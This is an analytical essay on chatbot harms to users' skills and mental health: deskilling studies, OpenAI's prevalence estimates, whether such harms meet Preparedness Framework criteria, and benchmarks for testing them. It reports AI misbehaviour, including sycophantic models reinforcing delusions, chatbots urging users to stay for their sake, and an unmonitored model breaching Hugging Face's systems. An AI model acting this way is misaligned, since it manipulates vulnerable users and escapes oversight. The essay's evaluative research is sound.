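Handing a mental task to a tool is often harmless. An accountant who uses a calculator probably gets slower at long division but doesn't need the lost speed. The loss matters if people still have to do the task when the tool isn't there, check the tool's answers, or use the skill to learn something harder. For example, a nurse who lets software calculate a dose still needs to notice when the answer is ten times too large.

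The most informative experiments test people after taking the AI away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, in a study published in 2025. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave hints designed with teachers instead of providing answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

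Adults learning to code can have the same problem. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

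The evidence on writing is weaker. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brain activity. Most ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written, and their recordings showed the weakest connections between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it. One would expect less brain activity when a tool does part of the work, so the recordings can't show that anyone became worse at writing.

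Experienced professionals can also lose skills they already have. In 2025 researchers reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. This was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain some of the fall. The software was also an image recognition tool rather than a chatbot. The result is still worrying, because a growth that the doctor would once have noticed could harm a patient.

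Denton and colleagues point out that AI can erode the expertise people need to supervise it. A programmer who has never learned to debug code can't easily tell when the assistant has made a mistake. They add that AI can give learners a false sense of competence, so satisfied users may not notice that they have learned little. But they cite evidence that careful design can support learning, which fits the results from the hint-giving tutor in Turkey.

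These experiments suggest that people who let AI do the work while they are supposed to be learning often learn less. They don't establish that chatbots weaken reasoning in general, and none of them followed people for years.

### One category or several

There are reasons to group all these effects with emotional dependence. Denton and colleagues link them to training that rewards immediate satisfaction, since a student may prefer a finished answer for much the same reason that a lonely user prefers constant reassurance. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute both deskilling and addiction to over-reliance. They propose chatbots that exercise users' memory and critical thinking and encourage them to disengage.

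Sycophancy provides the strongest link between chatbots' effects on judgement and on emotional attachment. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a chatbot that agreed with people made them more inclined to bring it their personal problems and less satisfied with human company. Feeling understood accounted for much of the shift towards the chatbot, while greater certainty did not. The effect of one-sided advice, which might look cognitive, was therefore partly emotional. It would make little sense for separate teams to study sycophancy as a cause of bad judgement and as a cause of attachment.

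Persuasion has less in common with dependence. It can affect someone who has plenty of friends and uses a chatbot only once, and much of the harm may fall on other people, as when false claims influence an election. The experiments gave models a side to promote, whereas the lonely woman in the earlier example was talking to a neutral assistant. Fact-checking and a ban on hidden goals would protect voters but do almost nothing to help her.

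Loss of skill fits even less well, because an accurate, neutral and rather cold assistant can cause it. Schools and employers can provide part of the remedy by deciding when people should practise without AI. A chatbot can help by giving a student hints, but hints would frustrate somebody who just wants to convert a recipe from cups to grams.

The remedies can also conflict. A chatbot that challenges its users more is less sycophantic, but it has more opportunity to impose its own views. A good tutor asks questions and keeps a student working, but a safeguard against dependence might encourage the student to log off.

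Sycophancy therefore belongs with emotional dependence, while persuasion fits better under manipulation. Loss of skill needs its own measures. A company could still make one team responsible for all three, as long as it didn't combine the results into a single wellbeing score. With a combined score, it could make its chatbot less flattering and report an improvement even though students who used it were learning less.

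## Are the harms common and severe enough to count as a frontier risk?

A real harm may still be too rare or mild to justify the precautions that developers take against biological weapons. Outsiders struggle to count the people affected because the companies hold almost all of the conversations. The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI, which in October 2025 estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI was reporting at the time.

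| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones, so the 1.2 million leaves out people who only hinted at suicide.

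OpenAI based the estimates on detailed written guides describing such conversations and on a system that flags them in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially and might not be comparable with later measurements. It does not seem to have published newer estimates for the same three groups. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which might include newer estimates.

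If a chatbot had one billion weekly users, even 0.15% of them would be 1.5 million people. The total over a year could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if they were the same people each week, to 78 million, if they were different people every week. OpenAI's weekly figure isn't enough to determine where the total falls in that range.

### False alarms

OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the estimates. Suppose that 0.15% of users really are at risk of suicide, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

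| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct, even though the classifier isn't especially bad. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags.

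Counting every flagged user as at risk would give an estimate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true share of 0.15%. An analyst who knew the classifier's error rates could subtract the expected false alarms and recover the true share. But if the analyst overestimated the false alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point, as 1.1% instead of 1%, the same flags would give an estimate of about 0.04%, which would miss most of the people at risk.

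OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It did not give its system's error rates or explain whether it had corrected the estimates for them, so the true figures could be well above or below the published ones.

### Signs, diagnoses and injuries

Even a correct flag identifies only a sign in a conversation, which is not enough for a diagnosis. Someone who writes that the neighbours are listening through the wall may be psychotic, drafting a short story, or describing something real. A psychiatrist would want to know how long the belief had lasted, whether evidence could change it, and how the person was coping otherwise.

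The categories are not clearly separated. Moore and colleagues distinguish delusions, which are a symptom, from psychosis, in which delusions occur with hallucinations, disorganised thinking or trouble functioning. OpenAI's guide treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, so its 0.07% figure may leave out people like Allan Brooks, who had one elaborate false belief. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be its own diagnosis, notes that nobody can tell how many of the 560,000 people had psychosis and how many had delusions associated with AI.

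The figures also don't measure what the chatbot contributed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 lives with schizophrenia, almost five times the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Existing illness could therefore account for every sign that OpenAI counted, even though many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week and some never use ChatGPT.

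The comparison for suicide is similar. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults reported making a suicide plan in the previous year. If ChatGPT's users resembled those adults and everyone with a plan told the chatbot, each of them would have to mention it in five or six different weeks of the year to produce OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%. That frequency is not obviously too high or too low, so the estimate gives no reason to think that ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than other people.

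ChatGPT is certainly part of the cause when users become attached to it, but it is uncertain whether the attachment harms them. OpenAI counted 1.2 million people with "potentially heightened" attachment, and some of them may simply be fond of the chatbot.

### Other counts

Medical records give much lower numbers. The Vanderbilt researchers linked chatbots to psychosis in about one patient in 7,700, and the Danish team found possible harm of any kind in about one in 1,400. All the patients had received psychiatric care, so their rates would not apply to the public. Doctors' notes also probably missed some cases.

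Anthropic's rate for Claude is one conversation in 1,300 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. This measures the harm more directly than OpenAI's figures do, because it reflects what the chatbot wrote as well as the user's state. But it is a rate per conversation, and one person can have hundreds of conversations in a year.

Surveys of people who report harm give a better idea of how severe the harm can be. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports. The researchers judged that 102 of them involved delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, four mentioned a death by suicide and five mentioned harm to others. Only about a third mentioned earlier mental illness, and 6% mentioned earlier psychosis, though people may have left out their history or never had a diagnosis.

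These cases are serious, but the survey can't show how common they are, since people who had come to no harm had little reason to reply. Nor do the reports establish that a chatbot caused the four deaths. Many people show signs of trouble, but those signs are weak evidence of harm, and the rate of apparent harm can't be calculated without knowing how many users the cases came from.

### The five criteria

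Sam Altman has connected mental health with OpenAI's work on severe risks. On 27 December 2025 he advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who would be responsible for the framework that covers those risks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025) quotes his remark that the company had seen "a preview" that year of the potential impact of models on mental health. In the same sentence he warned that models were beginning to find critical vulnerabilities in computer systems. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity under the framework, but it did not track mental health, and Altman didn't say that it should start.

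Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. OpenAI does not require evidence of how often the harm occurs, and notes that new risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. Researchers have proposed a causal path for delusions, a feedback loop of validation, elaboration and isolation. Delusions therefore probably qualify, although a sceptic can object that the loop makes one person ill at a time and would have to repeat thousands of times to count as severe, and that small models can produce some of the same effects. Dependence is more doubtful, because the path from attachment to death or grave injury is much less clear.

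The measurability criterion is harder to meet. It requires OpenAI to be able to test for capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. OpenAI already scores its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, including emotional reliance, so supporters of a wellbeing category can point to existing tests. But those tests measure how a model normally behaves. A capability test is meant to find the most that an attacker could get out of a model, and OpenAI runs it on a version that hardly ever refuses. A capability test for flattery would be almost pointless, since nearly any chatbot can flatter a user when told to.

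OpenAI could adapt the method. It already considers how a model tends to behave in at least one of its framework's research areas, the undermining of safeguards, where it looks at a model's "ability and propensity". The more serious problem is that nobody has shown that a model with a better score harms fewer people. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

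For severity, OpenAI requires a plausible threat model that leads to "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or to economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". It says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. People who consider wellbeing harms a frontier risk can argue that they meet this threshold with modest assumptions. If ChatGPT had caused or gravely worsened the illness of 1% of the 560,000 people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people. The framework doesn't define grave injury, but a psychotic episode that ends someone's career or marriage could reasonably count.

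The same arithmetic applies to deaths. About nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. Among a billion users who resembled the world's population, that would be around 90,000 deaths a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the number by 3%, they would cause 2,700 deaths a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If they lowered it by 3%, they would prevent 2,700 deaths a year. Existing research could not detect a change of that size in either direction, so severe harm is possible but so far cannot be confirmed.

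To be net new, an outcome must have been impossible to produce at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Cults, fraudsters and online forums drew people into delusion and dependence long before then, and the companion app Replika already had millions of users. But no cult leader could hold private conversations with hundreds of millions of people at any hour, for free or for a small subscription, and the companion apps of 2021 could not have given Brooks three weeks of convincing mathematics. Because OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021 and not with last year's cheap models, this criterion is easier for a wellbeing category to meet than one might expect.

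The last criterion is the hardest to meet. The harm must be felt immediately, or be inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. Dependence grows over months, people can recover from delusions, as Brooks did, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. A death cannot be remedied, but the criterion applies to the severe outcome as a whole. If a chatbot were contributing to thousands of deaths over a year, its developer could in principle notice after the first few dozen and prevent most of the rest.

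Supporters can reply that somebody has to notice a harm before it can be remedied. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could lead to a "hard-to-track" acceleration in capabilities, with harm that might be impossible to undo. Additional deaths are also very hard to track among 90,000 that would have happened anyway. This is a good reply, but it depends on poor monitoring, which a company can improve. A risk has to meet all five criteria, so failing this one would be enough to keep wellbeing off the list.

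### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI has already removed one risk of this kind, persuasion, from its framework. Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version, published in December 2023. In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criteria persuasion failed.

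In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Under the first version of the framework, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and he thought the company that built such a model should still be concerned about that power.

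The appeal to society is weaker for wellbeing, because the developer alone decides how its chatbot answers a frightened user. Version 2 does mention emotional wellbeing in its passage on persuasion, as a topic OpenAI continues to study outside the framework.

The later history of persuasion also shows that the five criteria don't alone determine which risks OpenAI covers. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 includes harmful manipulation because the company wrote that document to satisfy the law, though OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A regulator could also require developers to assess wellbeing risks, whether or not those risks met OpenAI's own criteria.

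### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports two events behind the decision. Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the second model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

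OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The new framework would combine monitoring, alignment and security. The announcement contains nothing about mental health or dependence.

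OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. It used the existing Critical threshold to classify Astra on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model under the same framework two days later. The company's safety news page, *Safety*, lists no new framework among its entries from 7 October to 9 November. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, so the revision is late by the company's own timetable.

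Who will apply it is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The revision could still add a wellbeing category, but everything OpenAI has published about it concerns models that escape control or attack computers.

### Adding up separate harms

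Whether chatbots do enough harm to count depends above all on whether a developer may add up injuries that happen one at a time. The threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". OpenAI introduces this threshold with the word "including", so it leaves open other ways for a risk to qualify, but it gives no figure for harm that accumulates. The Preparedness Framework speaks of thousands of people without mentioning a single incident or a period of time. Three invented cases show how much the wording matters:

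| Case | Deaths | More than 50 in a single incident? | Thousands of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down hospital computers | 60 in a day | Yes | No |
| A chatbot with a billion users causes one additional death per million users each year | 1,000 a year | No, however long it continues | After two years, if OpenAI adds the years together |
| A faulty update makes a chatbot encourage delusions | 60 in a month, in separate conversations | Only if the update counts as the incident | No |

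The chatbot in the second row causes more deaths every month than the hospital attack does in total, but it would never cross the single-incident threshold.

There are good reasons for such a rule. When 60 people die in one attack, investigators can usually establish what happened, but 1,000 additional deaths among 90,000 would be visible only in statistics, if at all. Sudden disasters also overwhelm hospitals and governments, while slow harm leaves time to change course. Without some limit, almost any popular technology would qualify. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and most countries deal with them through licences, seat belts and speed limits, without assessing each new car for catastrophic risk. If a frontier framework included every harm of that size, the people applying it would have little attention left for pandemics.

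Even so, 1,000 separate deaths are no less bad than 60 together. Other safety fields routinely add up scattered injuries. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that it had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. It took a trial with a comparison group to reveal the harm, because each patient alone seemed merely unlucky.

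The Vioxx case supports arguments on both sides. It shows that a rule based on single incidents can miss a disaster, and that a great many people can die before the disaster becomes obvious. But drug law was the right place to deal with it, and painkillers didn't need to be put in the same risk category as biological weapons. Someone who wants chatbots to go through trials before release, as medicines do, could ask for that under product law.

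Separate injuries from a chatbot do resemble a single event in that everyone who uses a given model gets the same flaw at the same time. A bad therapist harms a few dozen patients, and other therapists make different mistakes, whereas OpenAI's flattering update reached a product with 500 million weekly users within days. People reasonably call a contaminated batch of medicine one incident, even though the patients fall ill in different houses. A regulator could treat a faulty release the same way, and the third case in the table would then cross the threshold. That approach would not cover harm that continues at a steady low rate from one model to the next, which is what worries many people about dependence.

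The single-incident rule is therefore reasonable for deciding when to halt a release in an emergency, but it is a poor test of whether a risk deserves study. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm. A rule that ignores scattered harm makes the dilemma worse, because a company that doesn't have to add up cases has less reason to collect them.

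OpenAI's framework already has a weaker option than tracking, called a "Research Category", for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better measurements for these capabilities, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, but no score in such a category holds up a release by itself. Current categories include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. If OpenAI added wellbeing, it would have to work out how many injuries its products cause before anyone had to agree on a limit.

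## Can a model be tested for these harms before release?

Testers can check whether a model could help someone build a pathogen by asking it technical questions and having experts mark the answers. Wellbeing risks are harder to test because the harm happens to the user and may take weeks of conversation to appear. The harm also depends on the person. A chatbot's advice to trust her instincts might help one woman leave a violent partner but endanger another who believes that her neighbours are poisoning her. Researchers also can't ethically encourage a volunteer's delusion to see whether it takes hold.

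Testers therefore score what the chatbot writes and assume that better replies do less harm. Many use multi-turn evaluations, which score a model on a whole conversation rather than a single reply. Their methods differ mainly in who writes the user's messages and who decides what counts as a good reply.

### Compliance with company policy

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the two tests the company added in October 2025, one on emotional reliance and one on mental health, which covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades whether each reply complies with company policy. GPT-5's compliance on the mental health test rose from 27% in August to 93% in October, an even larger gain than on emotional reliance. Scores in an older category, messages showing an intent to self-harm, rose only from 87% to 93%.

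OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing hard cases helps testers find faults but can exaggerate progress. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each mishandle 10% of conversations, but their mistakes are unrelated. If testers keep only the conversations that the older version mishandled, the older one will score 0% and the newer one about 90%, even though they are equally good. OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, so some of the improvement is probably real, but these scores can't show how much.

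OpenAI still relied mainly on policy compliance when it tested Astra. Developers also report results on HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), HealthBench has become the core of health testing in documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The paper compares 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations relevant to mental health, using three language models from different companies as judges. The leading models were statistically tied, which could mean that they are all safe or that they share faults the test doesn't detect.

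### Benchmarks written by clinicians

In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests focused on emergencies, while the new one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria for scoring the replies.

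That is about four criteria per conversation, and their weights affect what a good score means. In an invented example, a woman caring for her father, who has dementia, writes that she can't cope any more. The experts might give three points for recognising her exhaustion, three for suggesting a practical way to get some rest, and four for checking whether either of them is in danger. A warm, practical reply that never asked about danger would still earn six points out of ten.

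*K-Bench* (2026) also covers more than emergencies. A ten-person panel that included clinicians, AI developers and former patients decided that it should measure whether a chatbot can explore a risk while keeping the conversation safe and therapeutically competent. Clinicians rated simulated conversations independently and then agreed on shared ratings, which the team used to calibrate an automated judge.

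Calibration can make an automated judge's ratings match those of clinicians, but the clinicians are predicting how a patient would react, and they often disagree with each other. Outsiders can check open benchmarks for mistakes, but developers can also train on the questions, so a model's score may rise without much change in how it responds to real users.

### Simulated users

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The team, mostly from the MIT Media Lab, used GPT-5 to turn the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. GPT-5 then wrote each user's messages, which grew more worrying in stages based on clinical models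 of how the condition develops.

In one addiction scenario, a young girl first tells the chatbot about her puppy. Later she calls the chatbot her secret best friend, hides it from her teacher and misses part of a ballet class to talk to it. By the end she is crying and threatening to smash her iPad if the chatbot doesn't come back.

The researchers sent these messages to four models. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. It rated 53% of replies as helpful and 37% as harmful, with large differences between models:

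| Model | Helpful replies, average across conditions | Helpful at the first stage | Helpful at the fourth stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 36% | 49% |
| Sao10K Euryale | 26% | 26% | 27% |

Three of the four models did much better once the trouble was obvious, although the suicide scenarios had only three stages and so aren't included in the fourth-stage results. GPT-5 did worst on addiction, where 72% of its replies were helpful. Euryale, a hobbyist-adapted model that many people use for companionship and role-play, did worst overall.

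The main weakness is that GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance. The girl becomes desperate whatever the chatbot replies, so the test can't show whether a good reply early on would have helped her. The judge was also given each scenario's intended ending but not the earlier conversation, so it is poorly placed to assess harm that accumulates. Some of the original cases rest on allegations in lawsuits, so the link between the chatbot's behaviour and the outcome is uncertain in those cases.

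Other researchers have a language model play the user and respond to the chatbot, as in SIM-VAIL, the audit system described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). An automated judge scores the conversations on several aspects of mental health, and clinicians rated a sample to check its scores. SIM-VAIL looks for replies that would be kind to most people but could worsen a particular illness, such as endless reassurance for someone with health anxiety. *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that across 810 conversations, chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. But a language model generates the simulated patients' behavior, and real patients may behave differently.

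Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tried to make its simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. It looked for 14 behaviours that it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

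The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but some still failed when a user presented distress as a task, such as writing a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own death.

Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often real conversations go wrong. All were suicidal, psychotic or manic, which leaves out people who are slowly becoming dependent. Transluce found that, apart from banners offering crisis resources, the public apps were not generally safer than the developers' programming interface. This addresses a common objection to outside tests, which is that they usually use that interface and so miss the apps' extra safeguards.

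In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested for a wider range of harms, including lost skills. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures. Models avoided undesirable behaviour in 53% of evaluations overall, but in only 16% of those about learning and skills. The models' ranking depended on the weight given to each measure, so a company could improve its position by choosing the weights.

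### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* avoids invented users by replaying parts of real conversations in which users had delusions. The tested model receives up to 20 messages from the original transcript and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply and discard it, then continue with what the original chatbot wrote. The user's messages are real, but they were written in response to a different chatbot. If the tested model had gently questioned the user's theory, the user's next message might have been quite different.

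GPT-5.4 wrote delusional replies, which include those that endorse a user's delusion, 16% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. But larger, newer or more deliberative models were not reliably better or worse than others. This is further evidence that wellbeing risks don't simply grow with capability.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and this rose to 41% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. Testing only short conversations could therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who use it most.

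*DelusionEval* also shows how selecting bad cases can exaggerate progress. In the original transcripts, 86% of the replies were delusional, and GPT-4o had written at least 64% of all the replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, 50% of its replies were delusional. They had expected a drop because they had selected the conversations for being harmful. A company that tested a new model this way could mistake such a drop for an improvement.

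### Detecting risky behaviour

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose testing for behaviours that might lead to psychological harm, without trying to judge whether a user has been harmed. The team at Microsoft chose eight behaviours that a detector can recognise in a single reply. In four, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree regardless of the evidence, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

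The best detector uses a classifier that needs little compute to pick out suspicious replies, then a language model to check them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the true cases, averaged across the eight behaviours. It was weakest at recognising claims to feel emotions. These behaviours were much more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of flags would probably be false alarms in normal use.

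Akpinar and colleagues then ran the detector on real conversations. It flagged 15% of the chatbots' replies to the users in *DelusionEval*, and 1.5% in a sample from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chats. The WildChat figure is doubtful, because the language model alone flagged only 0.4%, and the detector should never flag a reply unless the language model flags it too. In the *DelusionEval* chats, the behaviours clustered. After a chatbot asked a user to stay for its own sake, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. A company could therefore ignore single flags and investigate conversations with repeated flags.

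The detector would miss a lot of harmful behaviour. In the earlier invented conversation, the chatbot encouraged a man's isolation but showed none of the eight behaviours, since it never claimed to have feelings or to be better than his sister. The researchers chose these behaviours partly because they are easy to recognise in one reply, and acknowledge that the list is incomplete.

### From scores to outcomes

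No one has shown that any of these tests predicts how users fare, and Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link their measurements to outcomes. A model might score higher without helping people, either because it behaves differently with real users than it did in the test or because its better behaviour doesn't benefit them.

Researchers have made some progress on the first problem by using real transcripts and comparing apps with programming interfaces. They know much less about the second. Transluce comes closest to addressing it, since half of its 14 behaviours have a clinically validated effect on people in crisis. But clinicians learned about those effects from contact between people. Someone may react differently when a chatbot suggests calling a friend, especially after hearing it every night for a month.

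A test could reward the wrong behaviour. If clinicians gave points for warmth, a developer might raise a chatbot's score by making it warmer. In trials, warmer chatbots made people more attached without improving their mental health. A crisis test could likewise reward needless referrals to a hotline.

The tests are still useful for finding obvious failures, such as a chatbot telling a frightened man that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. We don't need a trial to know that this reply is wrong. Evidence about outcomes is more important when the right reply is unclear, as when deciding how often to ask a lonely user about friends.

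### Before and after release

Testing before release is the only way to find a fault before it reaches the public. Testers can also give the same simulated user to two models, which is impossible with real people. But testers may miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a billion users each had one conversation a week, the same failure would happen 100,000 times a week.

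Transluce's 50,000 conversations average about 650 per model version. Simulating people in crisis makes failures easier to find, but only the kinds that testers have thought of. Testers had not thought of sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update.

Monitoring after release covers real relationships, including those that last for months. It can reveal new uses of a product, or harm from a feature added later, such as memory. However, some people will already have been exposed to any harm, and the company has to process very private conversations. The Microsoft detector analyzes only the chatbot's replies, which gives users some protection, but a reply that begins "I'm so sorry about your husband" still reveals what the user confided.

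A company can also release a model in stages, first to a small share of adult users, and widen access only if monitoring finds nothing alarming. This exposes fewer people to an unexpected fault. It would work well for a sudden fault like the one in the GPT-4o update, but poorly for dependence that takes six months to develop, unless the company was willing to wait that long.

### What a wellbeing threshold would need

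A wellbeing threshold in a frontier framework would need four parts. The examples in this table are invented:

| Part | Example | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| A measured behaviour | The share of long simulated conversations in which the model encourages a user to withdraw from other people | Tests of related behaviour, many of them using short conversations |
| A trigger level | More than 1% of those conversations | OpenAI has announced no score for emotional reliance that would delay a release |
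| A required safeguard | The company retrains the model, or releases it without memory, until it passes | The technical means, but no published rule that ties them to a score |
| A check on outcomes | The company compares users of the new and old versions over several months | Methods from randomised trials, but no link to any of these tests |

The threshold would have to apply to the model's normal behaviour rather than its capabilities, and the company would have to allow for chance. Suppose a model encourages withdrawal in 20 of 3,000 test conversations, or 0.67%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to just over 1%, so the company couldn't confidently rule out a true rate above the 1% limit. A cautious rule would require the whole interval to be below 1%. If the 3,000 conversations came from only 150 simulated users, the uncertainty would be greater, because conversations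 with the same user tend to go wrong in similar ways.

The 1% figure is arbitrary. Nobody knows how many people would be harmed at that rate, or how many fewer at 0.5%. A company could start with a provisional limit, perhaps its previous model's score, so that no release made the behaviour worse. It would then need evidence about outcomes to decide whether the limit was too strict or too lax.

The company could get that evidence by randomly choosing which consenting adults receive the new version first. Suppose 10% of users normally report that they have tried and failed to cut down, and the new version reduces this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 13,500 people in each group. For a rarer harm that fell from seven to six cases per 10,000 users, it would need about a million in each group. Few academic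 teams could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

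## How can the harms be weighed against the benefits?

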